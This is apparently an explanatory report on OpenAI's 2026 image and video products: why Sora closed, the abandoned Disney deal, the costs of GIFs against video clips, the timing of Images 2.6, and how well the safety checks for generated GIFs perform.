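Several journalists also connected the closure with OpenAI's plans for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock market. In March, Reuters reported that the IPO could happen before the end of 2026. Investors want to know how a company will make money and what lawsuits it may face, and Sora would have raised awkward questions about both. Axios argued that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risks ahead of a listing. MediaPost made a similar argument about Sora's falling use and revenue.

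OpenAI took a formal step towards a listing less than three months later. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) reports that on June 8 the company said it had confidentially filed draft IPO documents. But it added that it hadn't decided on a date and that "it may be a while", since some of its plans would probably be easier to carry out as a private company.

This makes it less likely that OpenAI was rushing to tidy up its business in March, though it may have expected to list sooner at that point. The IPO explanation also relies mostly on timing. Altman and Brockman didn't give the IPO as a reason in their interviews, and the journalists who mention it were interpreting the company's position. The IPO motive is also hard to separate from the turn to business customers, because OpenAI would have wanted a more profitable product whether or not it planned to sell shares. The closure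 also ended a partnership with Disney that investors might well have liked.

### The Disney deal

In December 2025, about three months before the closure, OpenAI and Disney announced a three-year agreement that made Disney the first major company to license its characters to Sora. Disney listed more than 200 characters from its own films and from Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars, including Mickey Mouse, Simba and Darth Vader. Users could also have included the characters' costumes, vehicles and surroundings. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices, so users could have put an animated Iron Man in a clip, but not one with Robert Downey Jr.'s face or voice.

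The agreement would also have let people make images of the same characters in ChatGPT, and Disney+ would have shown a selection of fans' Sora videos. Disney planned to build products with OpenAI's API and give ChatGPT to its employees. The companies expected the first licensed videos and images in early 2026.

Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which give their holder the right to buy more shares later at an agreed price. The warrants were apparently OpenAI's payment for the use of characters such as Mickey Mouse, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal included no cash licensing fee. Reports that Disney had already invested the money were premature, because the announced deal still needed final contracts and the approval of both boards.

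The companies never completed the deal. Two people told Reuters that it hadn't closed and that no money had changed hands, and a source told Axios that no money had been exchanged. OpenAI had no investment to return. It lost the prospect of $1 billion, which was less than 1% of what it was raising from other investors. That was probably too little for OpenAI to keep a product that used chips it wanted for something else.

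On the evening of Monday, March 23, teams from OpenAI and Disney met to work on a project linked to Sora. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping the product. "It was a big rug-pull," a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Altman later said he had warned Disney's former and current chief executives, Bob Iger and Josh D'Amaro, before the decision, and that D'Amaro's first response was "I get it". Both accounts can be true if Disney's leaders knew before the project staff did.

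In its statement, Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business and to shift its priorities elsewhere". That goes further than OpenAI's announcement, which covered the Sora app and API and didn't rule out making another video product. Altman said in his interview that he still loved generative video.

The rest of the partnership was uncertain. TheWrap reported that the companies were reconsidering Disney's plans to use the API and ChatGPT. Altman said they were still looking for something to do together, and one of Reuters' sources said the talks included another possible investment.

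## What does motion cost as a GIF and as a video?

At API prices, a high-quality six-frame GIF probably costs between 4 and 25 cents, while a ten-second Sora 2 clip cost a dollar. The GIF is cheaper mainly because it has so few frames. Sora cost less per frame, so GIFs save money only when they are short.

### How OpenAI charges for pictures

OpenAI bills developers for images by the token, a small unit of data that a model reads or produces. The number of tokens in a picture depends on its size and on the quality the developer requests. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for Images 2.6, so an 824-token picture, an example from its price calculator, costs about 2.5 cents.

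The output price is the same as for Images 2.5. OpenAI's September price list for the 2.5 models also included input charges of $5 per million text tokens and $8 per million image tokens. At those rates, a 100-token prompt costs 0.05 cents. The cost of starting from a photo is harder to work out. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that OpenAI hasn't documented how many tokens an uploaded picture uses. If a cat photo took 1,000 tokens, it would add 0.8 cents.

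Quality makes a much bigger difference. In *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, Anvisha Pai, who runs the design company Moda, tested the more precise of the two 2.5 models on 12 prompts through fal, which rents out access to AI models. Pai estimated that most of the high-quality pictures cost $0.041 each. Because fal doesn't report the actual charge for each picture, Pai used its published price for a typical picture of about that size.

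Pai also made the same concert poster at all five quality settings. The table shows what six frames would cost at those prices if the model drew them either as six separate pictures or together on one sheet, which costs the same as one picture.

| Quality | Six frames on one sheet | Six separate pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.005 | $0.03 |
| Medium | $0.01 | $0.06 |
| High | $0.041 | $0.25 |
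| Extra high | $0.074 | $0.44 |
| Maximum | $0.165 | $0.99 |

These prices are for Images 2.5, and the 2.6 models may use a different number of tokens at the same setting. The difference is probably small at high quality. Artlist (2026), which resells access to both releases, charges 100 credits for a high-quality still at its smallest size, whether it is made with 2.5 or 2.6. At low and medium quality, it charges ten credits more for 2.6.

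The same setting name can also mean different prices in different versions. Pai found that "high" in Images 2.5 cost a quarter as much as "high" in Images 2.0, while the new "maximum" cost as much as the old "high". Segmind's *GPT Image 2.5 API* also reports a fourfold drop in tokens. OpenAI had kept its price per token and spread the same range of token counts over five settings instead of three. Six separate pictures at "high" would have cost about a dollar with Images 2.0, as much as a ten-second Sora clip.

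### One picture or six?

Whether the GIF costs 4 or 25 cents depends on how the image model draws the frames, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The sheet in this example measures 1,024 by 1,536 pixels, the size for which fal charges $0.041. It fits exactly six 512-by-512-pixel frames in two columns and three rows. OpenAI used the same frame size for its monkey with the lantern. Six separate pictures of the sheet's size would have six times as many pixels, most of them wasted on a small GIF.

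OpenAI lists no extra charge for having the API assemble the frames into a GIF, but it hasn't published an example of what a GIF costs. It gives more detail about SVG files, saying that developers pay for both the reference picture and the tokens a second model uses to write the file.

Artlist's prices are the best outside evidence for the higher figure. Artlist charges as many credits for each frame of a GIF as for a still image. At high quality, a six-frame GIF costs 600 credits, and a 12-frame GIF, the longest Artlist offers, costs 1,200.

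But Artlist is a reseller and can set its own prices. It limits GIFs to 400 pixels, so 12 square frames contain at most 1.92 million pixels, fewer than two stills of 1,024 by 1,024. Customers still pay the price of 12 such stills. Artlist may be passing on an OpenAI charge that rises with each frame, or it may have chosen a simple price that leaves a comfortable margin.

Developers with access to the GIF preview could find out how OpenAI bills GIFs, because its responses to image requests include a token count. They could request a nine-frame GIF with 512-pixel frames and a 1,536-pixel-square still, using the same model and quality. If both used about the same number of tokens, OpenAI would be billing the GIF as one picture. If the GIF used several times as many, the higher estimate would be closer.

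A developer may also have to discard some results. OpenAI recommends tracking the cost per accepted image, which matters more for GIFs because one bad frame can spoil the loop. A developer who kept one GIF in three would pay about 12 cents per usable GIF at the lower estimate and 74 cents at the higher one.

### The same motion at Sora's prices

OpenAI charged for Sora by the second. OpenAI's *Sora 2* model page lists a price of $0.10 per second for video of 1,280 by 720 pixels, including sound. The more advanced version cost $0.30 to $0.70 per second, depending on resolution, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro*. OpenAI shut down both models in September, as scheduled, and offers developers no direct replacement.

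The table compares ten-second clips with the six-frame dancing cat, which lasts 0.9 seconds. It assumes that Sora's video had 24 frames per second.

| | Price per item | Price per second | Price per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF drawn on one sheet | $0.041 | 4.6 cents | 0.7 cents |
| GIF made from six separate pictures | $0.25 | 27 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Sora 2 | $1.00 | 10 cents | 0.4 cents |
| Sora 2 Pro, lowest resolution | $3.00 | 30 cents | 1.3 cents |
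| Sora 2 Pro, highest resolution | $7.00 | 70 cents | 2.9 cents |

The GIF costs between 1/24 and 1/4 as much as the Sora 2 clip. Cost per item is the relevant comparison for someone who wants a reaction image to send to a friend, because a longer clip wouldn't be any funnier.

A second of GIF costs less than half as much as a second of Sora 2 video if the model draws all the frames on one sheet. If it draws each frame as a separate picture, the GIF would cost nearly three times as much as the video, which is smoother and has sound.

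Slowing a GIF down is also an easy way to lower its price per second. At half speed, the same six pictures of the dancing cat cost half as much per second. A 16-frame GIF on one $0.041 sheet would cost about an eighth of a cent per second at its maximum length of 32 seconds.

The price per frame avoids this problem, and Sora 2's is lower in both comparisons. Its frames were also larger than the GIF's 512-pixel squares. For the same number of pixels, the high-quality sheet costs almost six times as much as Sora 2 video. This may be because successive video frames are so alike. Sora compressed footage in time as well as space, so it didn't have to generate the same floor from scratch 24 times a second. At the low quality setting, the sheet would cost less per pixel than Sora, but its frames would contain less detail.

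A GIF drawn on one sheet also has a maximum price. The most expensive still in fal's list for Images 2.5, at maximum quality and the largest size OpenAI allows, costs $0.40. Even at that setting, a single-sheet GIF would cost much less than a ten-second Sora 2 clip. The price of a video keeps rising with its length, by ten cents for every extra second.

### Prices and computing costs

OpenAI's prices are a poor guide to how much computing power each product needs, because the company may accept a different profit or loss on images than on video. The outside estimate that a ten-second Sora clip cost about $1.30 to make is uncertain, but if it is right, OpenAI was selling clips at a loss.

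The image models are clearer evidence that prices don't always reflect computing costs. OpenAI describes Flare as the smaller of the two 2.6 models but charges the same price per output token for both. In Pai's tests of the 2.5 versions, a typical picture took 22 seconds with Flare and 31 with Sunburst, yet fal listed the same prices for both. Flare probably needs less computing power than Sunburst.

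The price of a picture also doesn't include the cost of the language model that interprets the request in ChatGPT. In September, OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, then one of its most capable language models. If such a model wrote 200 tokens of instructions for the dancing cat, that would add one cent at API prices, a quarter of the price of the sheet. ChatGPT may use a cheaper model for this, but that would still add to the cost.

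### How many GIFs can a ChatGPT user make?

ChatGPT users pay a monthly subscription or nothing, rather than paying by the token, so OpenAI bears the cost of each extra picture and uses limits to control it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that image creation has its own limit and that ChatGPT shows users when they can try again. Free users get unlimited everyday text chats, though, subject to safeguards against abuse.

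OpenAI doesn't publish a fixed image limit for any of the main personal plans. Pai notes that the free limit changes with demand and that the Plus and Pro plans allow more. Older third-party figures give a rough idea of the limits. In March 2026, Zenken's *ChatGPT Usage Limits* (2026) listed three images a day on the free plan and ten times as many on the $8 Go plan. It described the $20 Plus plan's limit as "relaxed" and the $200 Pro plan's as "near-unlimited".

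Even Pro, the most expensive personal plan at $200 a month, had a limit. In *Image creation limit, 720 hour wait*, a thread on OpenAI's forum from before Images 2.6, several Pro subscribers report that they couldn't generate images. Some had reached the limit without making a single one, which sounds more like a counting error than a deliberate restriction.

OpenAI hasn't said whether a GIF counts as one image or several toward a user's limit. If the free limit were still three images a day and every frame counted, a free user couldn't make a nine-frame GIF. Since OpenAI offers the tool on the free plan, it probably counts each GIF as one image or gives GIFs a separate limit.

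### What would GIFs add to OpenAI's total?

OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, so even modest interest in GIFs could add a lot of work. If, for illustration, 1% of those images were GIFs and each needed six generations, they would take 240 million generations instead of 40 million. The weekly total would rise 5%, from 4 billion to 4.2 billion.

The increase equals GIFs' share of all images multiplied by the number of extra generations each GIF needs. With nine generations per GIF, the default number of frames, the same 1% would add 8%, and a 10% share would add 80%. But if the model draws every GIF on a single sheet of ordinary size, the increase is zero.

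At $0.041 each, the 200 million extra generations in the first example would cost $8.2 million a week, or about $1.2 million a day. That is slightly more than Sora reportedly lost each day, even though the GIF feature is supposed to be cheap.

But the sum almost certainly overstates the expense. At the same price, all 4 billion images would cost $8.5 billion a year, a huge amount for a service that many people use for free. OpenAI probably spends much less per picture, and many users may receive pictures below the high quality setting. At fal's low-quality price of half a cent, the extra generations would cost about $143,000 a day.

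Video would have cost more than GIFs at the same level of demand. If users had asked for 40 million ten-second Sora 2 clips a week, the clips would have cost $40 million a week at API prices. The same number of GIFs would cost $1.6 million with each GIF's frames on a single sheet, or $9.8 million with the frames as separate pictures.

These figures leave out the cost of developing the models. Unlike Sora, which needed its own line of research, the GIF tool uses an image model that OpenAI was already improving for stills. The tool probably cost much less to develop, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much extra training the animations required.

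## Why did Images 2.6 follow Images 2.5 by only two months?

OpenAI hasn't explained the timing, but the most likely reason is that Images 2.6 is a smaller release than the ones before it. Many of its additions are tools and file formats built around an image model that OpenAI had updated in September. OpenAI was also releasing products quickly that autumn. Competition and business customers' demand probably encouraged it to keep up that pace, though neither explains why it released the update in early November rather than, say, January.

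### OpenAI's image releases since 2025

The current series began on March 25, 2025, when OpenAI let GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main language model, draw pictures itself. ChatGPT had previously passed such requests to DALL·E, a separate series of image models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the new approach as significantly more capable, because the model could use everything it had learned in training when making a picture. It could also start from a user's photo and put legible text in its pictures.

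The feature went viral and brought millions of new users to ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Developers got access in April 2025. Willison complained that OpenAI had given their version "the terrible name gpt-image-1", which didn't indicate that GPT-4o was behind it.

GPT Image 1.5 followed in December. In *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese version of the announcement, OpenAI promised to generate images up to four times faster and to leave faces and logos intact when editing. Developers paid 20% less for image input and output. ChatGPT users got a separate page for images, with dozens of preset styles for people who didn't want to write a prompt.

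With Images 2.0, ChatGPT began to plan a picture before drawing it, although OpenAI limited this thinking mode to paying subscribers. The Next Web reports a claimed accuracy of about 99% for text inside pictures, in any language. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Images 2.0 Is a Real Leap With a Real Price Tag*, testers found that layouts and text needed only minor corrections, but were less sure that the model made financial sense for businesses.

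| Release | Date | Days since the previous release | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation | March 25, 2025 | | ChatGPT's language model draws pictures itself |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 16, 2025 | 266 | Faster pictures and more precise edits |
| Images 2.0 | April 21, 2026 | 126 | Planning, better text, sets of matching pictures |
| Images 2.5 | September 8, 2026 | 140 | Better likenesses, new editing tools, more speed |
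| Images 2.6 | November 4, 2026 | 57 | GIFs, saved references, controls for developers |

The first three gaps between releases averaged 177 days, about three times as long as the gap between 2.5 and 2.6. But OpenAI hadn't been speeding up steadily, since the gap between 2.0 and 2.5 was two weeks longer than the one before it. One short gap is too little to establish a new pace. OpenAI also seems to have seen this release differently, since it raised the version number by a tenth instead of the usual half point.

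### What changed in September and in November

Images 2.5 gave ChatGPT users several ways to explain what they wanted without describing everything in words. They can type "@Sketch", draw the rough layout of a room and have ChatGPT turn it into a finished picture. Templates for formats such as posters and merchandise let users fill in a message and choose a style. Users can also place a comment on the part of a picture they want to change. Axios tried the new version on a friend's tattoo design, circling one part and asking for a specific change there.

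Users can share the prompt along with the picture, so other people can repeat the idea with their own photos. OpenAI promoted a prompt, already going viral, that shows people what they would have looked like in the 1980s. In *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (2026), Android Authority welcomed the transparent backgrounds, which make stickers easier to create, but expected the templates to fill Instagram with bad posters.

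| | Images 2.5 | Images 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a picture | Sketch and templates | Saved reference images |
| Pointing to a change | Comments on pictures in ChatGPT | Markup through the API |
| New kinds of output | Transparent backgrounds | GIF and SVG files |
| Sharing | Prompts that others can reuse | Finished GIFs |
| Speed | Up to 50% less waiting than with 2.0 | "50% faster than before" |
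| Control for developers | Five quality levels instead of three | A complexity setting with three levels |
| Price per million image output tokens | $30 | $30 |

Several of the November additions extend the September ones. Comments let people point at a picture in ChatGPT, and markup lets developers build something similar into their own software. Saved reference images are more useful now that the model is better at preserving the subject.

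The newer complexity setting controls planning and is separate from the quality setting. OpenAI suggests low complexity for small jobs, such as changing a sign or a background, and high complexity for crowded layouts with a lot of text. More planning can take longer and may introduce changes nobody requested. Both 2.6 models default to high complexity, and OpenAI charges no separate fee for it.

If both speed claims hold, a picture that took 60 seconds with Images 2.0 might have taken 30 with Images 2.5 and would take 15 to 20 with Images 2.6, depending on what OpenAI means by "50% faster". But the September claim was for "up to" 50%, so the improvement will have been smaller for many pictures.

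### Is Images 2.6 a new model?

GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst are new models in the sense that developers can select them by name, alongside the 2.5 versions that OpenAI still offers. OpenAI also wrote a new system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety tests, and lists it on its *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI covered some other autumn releases, including the language model GPT-6.1 Terra, with an addendum to an existing card.

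The type of document OpenAI publishes isn't a reliable guide to the size of a change, though. In March 2025, it published only an addendum when it replaced its whole approach to making pictures. The company's descriptions are a better guide. It introduced Images 2.5 as "our new state-of-the-art image model", and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* calls it "a major step forward". In the subtitle of the 2.6 announcement, OpenAI promises faster images and "more control over editing rounds", which sounds more like an improvement to an existing product.

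Some of the new features don't depend on a new model. Markup also works with supported 2.5 models, according to TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's list of changes. SVG export relies partly on a separate model. Saving a picture under a name requires storage and a menu, and could have worked with Images 2.5. The new model probably matters most for speed, following the complexity setting and keeping a GIF's frames consistent.

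OpenAI discloses too little to settle how much Images 2.6 differs from 2.5. The Next Web reports that the company declined to say how Images 2.0 makes a picture. The model could gradually remove noise from the whole picture, build it piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence, or combine the two methods. OpenAI called it only a "generalist model" or "GPT for images". Without details of the training, nobody outside the company can check whether 2.6 is a further-trained version of 2.5. That seems likely, because 57 days would be very little time to design, train and test a new model from scratch.

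Users may even struggle to tell which version they have. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a Pro subscriber reports asking Codex to use Images 2.5 and finding version 2.0 named in the finished files' metadata. Codex may have used the older model, or OpenAI may have forgotten to update the label. Another forum member advised looking at the title in the browser window and accepting whatever OpenAI delivers. The names 2.5 and 2.6 are therefore less exact for other users than for developers, who choose a model.

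### How many people make the 4 billion images?

OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week when it released Images 2.5 and 4 billion when it released Images 2.6. GIFs can't explain the growth, because OpenAI published the second figure on the day it announced them. The increase came during the two months when Images 2.5 was the newest version.

The increase may also be smaller than it looks. "More than 3 billion" could mean 3.4 billion, in which case the total grew by about 18% instead of a third. And OpenAI mentioned Codex in the November count but not in the September count. If it left Codex out in September, part of the growth comes from counting more products.

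Neither figure shows how many people make pictures. In an interview reported by 董 in *重置之神”Tibo：我们又进入了“新AI时代”，市场还未理解这三大趋势*, Tibo Sottiaux, the OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT and Codex, put the number of users at about 1.2 billion. That would average 3.3 images per user per week, but many users may never ask for a picture. If one in ten made them all, they would average about 33 a week each.

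Images made through the API complicate this further. A shop whose software creates 100,000 product pictures a week would add as much to the total as 30,000 average users. Drafts presumably count too, so someone who asks for a picture of a cat and then requests four changes would add five images, though only the last may be useful. Faster generation makes it easier to try again, so the total could rise without any new users or more finished pictures.

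The totals don't measure retention either. To show retention, OpenAI would have to report how many of the people who made pictures in September were still making them in November. Sora's decline shows why retention matters. Pictures in ChatGPT have an advantage because people already open ChatGPT for other reasons, but some may still try the 1980s portrait once and never make another picture.

Revenue is even harder to estimate, because only API customers pay more when they make more pictures. Suppose a tenth of the 4 billion came through the API, a share invented for illustration. OpenAI would earn $2 million a week if each picture sold for half a cent, roughly the low-quality price, and about $16 million at 4.1 cents, the price of a typical high-quality picture.

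Even so, such high usage gives OpenAI a good reason to keep improving its image model. A gain in speed or a lower cost per image applies to billions of pictures a week, so it can pay for itself quickly. OpenAI therefore has less reason to hold improvements back for a bigger launch.

### Google and other rivals

Google has been OpenAI's main competitor in still images since it began releasing its Nano Banana models. Neowin dates the first to September 2025 and says Nano Banana 2, released in early 2026, is another name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The models drew new users to Google's Gemini app, much as GPT-4o's images had drawn them to ChatGPT. If OpenAI fell behind in images, it could therefore lose people who would also have used ChatGPT for writing or advice.

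In April 2026, OpenAI's Images 2.0 reached first place on Image Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of pictures, within 12 hours of its release. According to The Next Web, it scored 1,512 points, 242 more than Nano Banana 2, the largest lead the leaderboard had ever recorded. On the chess-style scale that such rankings use, people would be expected to prefer the picture from Images 2.0 in about 80% of direct comparisons between the two models, or 1 / (1 + 10^(−242/400)).

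That result came from the first hours of voting and predates both Images 2.5 and Images 2.6, so it is poor evidence of how worried OpenAI was about its rivals in November. A lead that large, if it lasted, would have given OpenAI plenty of time. But OpenAI and Google had traded first place by small margins for most of the year up to April, so OpenAI had reason to expect another challenge.

OpenAI's rivals were also moving towards editing and design work. Canva, the online design company, launched its own image model, Craft, on October 23. gen-ai.news' *Canva launches Craft image model with 2K output and API* (2026) reports that the model can write in 55 languages, plan layouts and produce editable elements. Ideogram, another maker of image models, advertises its version 4.6 as making precise edits without changing the rest of the picture. Its previous versions were 4.0 and 4.5, so Ideogram,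 like OpenAI, followed a .5 version with a .6.

Microsoft, long OpenAI's closest partner, has also moved to its own image models. It can generate images in its products without paying OpenAI for each one, which makes other business customers more important to OpenAI.

Competition explains OpenAI's continued investment in still images better than it explains the timing of Images 2.6. Canva's launch came only 12 days earlier, too late to have inspired GIFs, SVG export and a new system card. Neither OpenAI nor the press has identified a rival that forced the company to hurry.

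### Smaller releases and faster development

OpenAI appears to have released the features it had ready in November rather than wait for a more complete release. According to TrustList, developers could use the 2.6 models only through the part of the API that makes and edits single images. The 2.5 models also work in the part designed for conversations, where a user can ask for one change after another. OpenAI's developer guide had a short passage about the new models, but its code examples still used 2.5. GIFs were available to developers only in a limited preview.

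OpenAI was treating its language models in a similar way. Its safety page lists an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another for Luna dated October 29. Sottiaux gave his interview hours after a developer conference where OpenAI announced more than 20 products. He expected models to become cheaper and faster at an incredible rate, and told developers to plan for AI about ten times better within a year. However, OpenAI doesn't release everything as soon as it works. Sottiaux confirmed that it was holding back 6.1 Astra, a decision 董 attributes to the company's high standards for safety monitoring.

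Coding agents may also have helped OpenAI develop Images 2.6 faster. In an OpenAI chart of the company's own use of these agents, the median researcher's daily use was worth almost nothing until April 2026, around $150 in June and July, and around $600 by late August. If the image team followed the same pattern, it had much more help from agents while preparing Images 2.6 than it had for Images 2.0. However, the chart doesn't show how much sooner researchers finished their work.

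The 57 days also measure only the time between two announcements. Work on GIFs may have begun long before September. If two groups each needed 140 days and started 57 days apart, their releases would come 57 days apart without either group working faster than before.

Closing Sora might also have helped by freeing chips and people. OpenAI's credits for the December 2025 image release list Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, among the project's leaders, so the image and video teams were already working together. But the Sora researchers moved to robotics after the closure, and Images 2.5 took longer to arrive than Images 2.0 had. If the closure sped up the image releases, the effect didn't appear until the autumn.

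### What business customers and the product team wanted

A growing number of customers were building OpenAI's image models into their own products. On the day OpenAI released Images 2.5, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's image models are now inside Adobe's Firefly* that Adobe had added both versions to Firefly, its set of AI design tools. OpenAI's announcement quoted Axultan Alimkulov, head of product at the video company Higgsfield AI, who was most impressed by how well Flare understood "what not to change".

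SVG export, markup and the complexity setting in Images 2.6 are all useful to customers that make design software. A customer like Adobe can also offer its users a competitor's model, so OpenAI has an incentive to deliver these features soon. But business demand doesn't explain the whole release, because OpenAI gave GIFs and saved references to free ChatGPT users as well.

Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for images, described a different aim to Axios in September, saying that Sketch and the templates were meant to make people "more engaged in the process of creation". She also wanted ChatGPT's pictures to stop sharing a recognisable look. "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world," she said. Templates and viral prompts could have the opposite effect by encouraging thousands of people to make nearly the same picture.

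Saved references and single-frame editing fit Li's aim well, since they let people build on their own characters and correct details themselves. She was already the product lead for the December 2025 release, so the similarity between the two autumn versions may reflect one team working through a list. But her comments were about Images 2.5, and she didn't say when the next version would come.

Releasing a new model after only two months can be a nuisance for businesses, because it may respond differently to a prompt that a developer has spent weeks perfecting. OpenAI reduced that problem by keeping the 2.5 models available at the same token prices. An online shop can stay with 2.5, which it has already tested, through the holiday season and try 2.6 later.

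## What new safety problems do GIFs bring, and how well are they handled?

A GIF can be harmful even when every frame in it is harmless, so a safety check that examines frames one at a time can miss it. OpenAI added checks for GIFs with Images 2.6 and reports that they caught 77.7% of the violating items in a test (their overall recall). OpenAI's results for still images look much better, but they come from a different kind of test.

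### Harm that appears only in sequence

Six frames might show a man helping another man up from the ground. Played backwards, the same frames seem to show him pushing the other man down, so the GIF now depicts an assault even though no single frame has changed.

A GIF can show a sexual movement even when each frame shows a clothed person in a pose that would be unremarkable in a photo. If the user started from a photo of a real person, that person may never have agreed to it. Text can also be split across frames, so a threat or a slur may be obvious to someone who watches the whole loop even though each frame contains only part of it.

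Companies that make AI video already deal with this. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how the video company Runway checks video that it streams to users while the model is still generating the footage. Runway sends frames to a fast safety checker and stops the stream if the checker finds a problem. It checks the finished video again before anyone can download or share it, because a frame that seems fine alone may be a problem in context.

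Flashing GIFs can also cause physical harm, whatever the pictures show. In December 2016, a flashing GIF sent over Twitter gave the journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who has epilepsy, a seizure. The usual accessibility guideline for websites is no more than three flashes in any second, unless the flashing area is small. At OpenAI's default of 0.2 seconds per frame, a GIF that alternated between light and dark would flash 2.5 times a second, just below the limit, and at double speed it would flash five times. A user could make such a GIF by accident, for example by animating a broken neon sign.

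Making a still-image checker stricter wouldn't solve these problems, because it would block more harmless GIFs and still couldn't assess movement. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, and its mistakes on different frames were independent, it would flag about 9% of harmless nine-frame GIFs. The real figure would probably be lower, because the frames in a GIF are so alike. To assess movement, the checker needs to analyze the frames together and in order.

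### How OpenAI checks a request

OpenAI described its safeguards for still images in the system card for Images 2.5. A language model first checks the user's request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image model starts. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines the text and any uploaded pictures together. This matters for edits because a harmless photo and a harmless-sounding instruction can be harmful in combination. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

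The checks for GIFs add to these layers. The prompt helps in checking a GIF because users often describe the movement they want. But a short request such as "make her dance" leaves most of the movement to the image model, so the final check has to judge what the model drew.

The API sends developers a GIF only when it is complete, so OpenAI can check the whole loop first, an advantage over companies that stream video. A checker also has at most 16 frames to compare. If the user edits a frame, the new sequence needs its own check.

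OpenAI had more material to check with Sora 2. The system card lists prompts, video frames, audio transcripts, users' comments and descriptions of the finished scenes. A written description can help detect harm that develops over time, because it can record that one person hit another even if no frame shows the moment of contact. Written descriptions could help with GIFs in the same way.

OpenAI does some of its monitoring after users have received their pictures. It said in September that it had expanded this work and ran several sets of evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors. It also combines automated systems with human reviewers to detect attempts to use its models for biological weapons or other biological harm, and suspends some accounts when it finds a pattern. Later review can stop a user from making more harmful pictures, but it can't recall a GIF the user has already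 sent.

### What a recall of 77.7% means

Testers measure recall by counting how many items the system catches from a set they have already judged to be violations. With a recall of 77.7%, it catches about 78 of every 100 and misses about 22.

The 22% figure describes only the violating items in the test, while most people ask for things like dancing cats. It is not the share of all GIFs that are harmful, or a user's chance of seeing a harmful one. The number of harmful GIFs that get through in practice also depends on how often people try to make them.

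Suppose again that 1% of OpenAI's weekly images, or 40 million, were GIFs, and that one GIF request in 1,000 would lead to a violation. Both rates are invented for illustration. There would be 40,000 violating GIFs a week for the system to catch, and it would miss about 8,900 of them, or roughly one in every 4,500 GIFs. If only one request in 100,000 would lead to a violation, it would miss about 89 a week. People who make harmful GIFs on purpose may also try repeatedly, which would raise the number missed.

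Even that wouldn't show how many people see harmful GIFs, because a user may delete one immediately or post it to a group with thousands of members.

Whether 77.7% is a good result depends on the items in the test. If most of them were harmful only in motion, the test concentrated on the hardest cases, and the system would probably do better on a more ordinary selection. If most contained a frame that was plainly harmful by itself, missing about 22% would be more worrying, because a good still-image checker should catch those. The overall figure also doesn't show whether the misses were concentrated in one category, such as sexual content.

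Recall says nothing about false alarms either. A system that blocked every GIF would have a recall of 100%, but nobody could use it.

### How the still-image results compare

For Images 2.5, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its rules and ran them through the whole system. It sorted the outcomes into three groups: the system produced a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the prompt, or an unsafe picture would have reached the user.

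The last column of the table, calculated from OpenAI's published figures, shows the share of prompts that the safeguards blocked, excluding prompts that led to safe pictures.

| Version | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share of unsafe attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | about 95% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% | about 93% |
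| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | about 93% |

Sunburst's 1.09% is a share of all the test prompts, including the 77% that led to a safe picture, while the GIF system's 22% is a share of violating items only. The two figures therefore don't show that GIFs are 20 times as dangerous.

The last column is closer to recall. By that measure, the safeguards for Sunburst missed about five unsafe attempts in 100, compared with 22 for GIFs. If the Sunburst safeguards had caught only 77.7% of the unsafe attempts in the still-image test, about 5% of the prompts would have led to an unsafe picture instead of 1.09%.

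Even this comparison is rough. Some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures, in which case the safeguards caught fewer real violations than the table suggests. The score also depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The same calculation gives Sunburst more than 99% for sexual content but 78% for prompts about wrongdoing, both violent and nonviolent, which is almost the same as the reported recall for GIFs. A test with more prompts about wrongdoing would therefore make the same still-image safeguards look much worse.

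OpenAI's strong result for sexual still images may also be less reassuring for GIFs. Sexual content is one of the categories where movement can matter most, and a still-image test can't measure the effect of movement.

Sunburst's improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain too. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between the versions in how often an unsafe picture got through. Some categories were small; the extremism percentages, for example, suggest a set of 39 prompts, so the fall from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with Images 2.5 would represent a single picture. OpenAI also warned that its automated labels may contain errors and that the prompts don't reflect how often people make such requests.

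### What went wrong with Sora

OpenAI knew about the main risks of AI video before it sold any. Its *Sora System Card*, which covers the first version of Sora, lists the misuse of people's likenesses and the creation of misleading or explicit videos among the risks.

In the Sora app, OpenAI tried to handle likenesses through consent. People could record themselves for the cameo feature and decide who could use the result. But OpenAI also allowed videos of dead historical figures, who couldn't record cameos. Users soon made clips that mocked Martin Luther King Jr. On October 16, 2025, a little over two weeks after the launch, OpenAI paused videos of King at the request of his estate. It also said representatives of other historical figures could ask it to exclude those figures.

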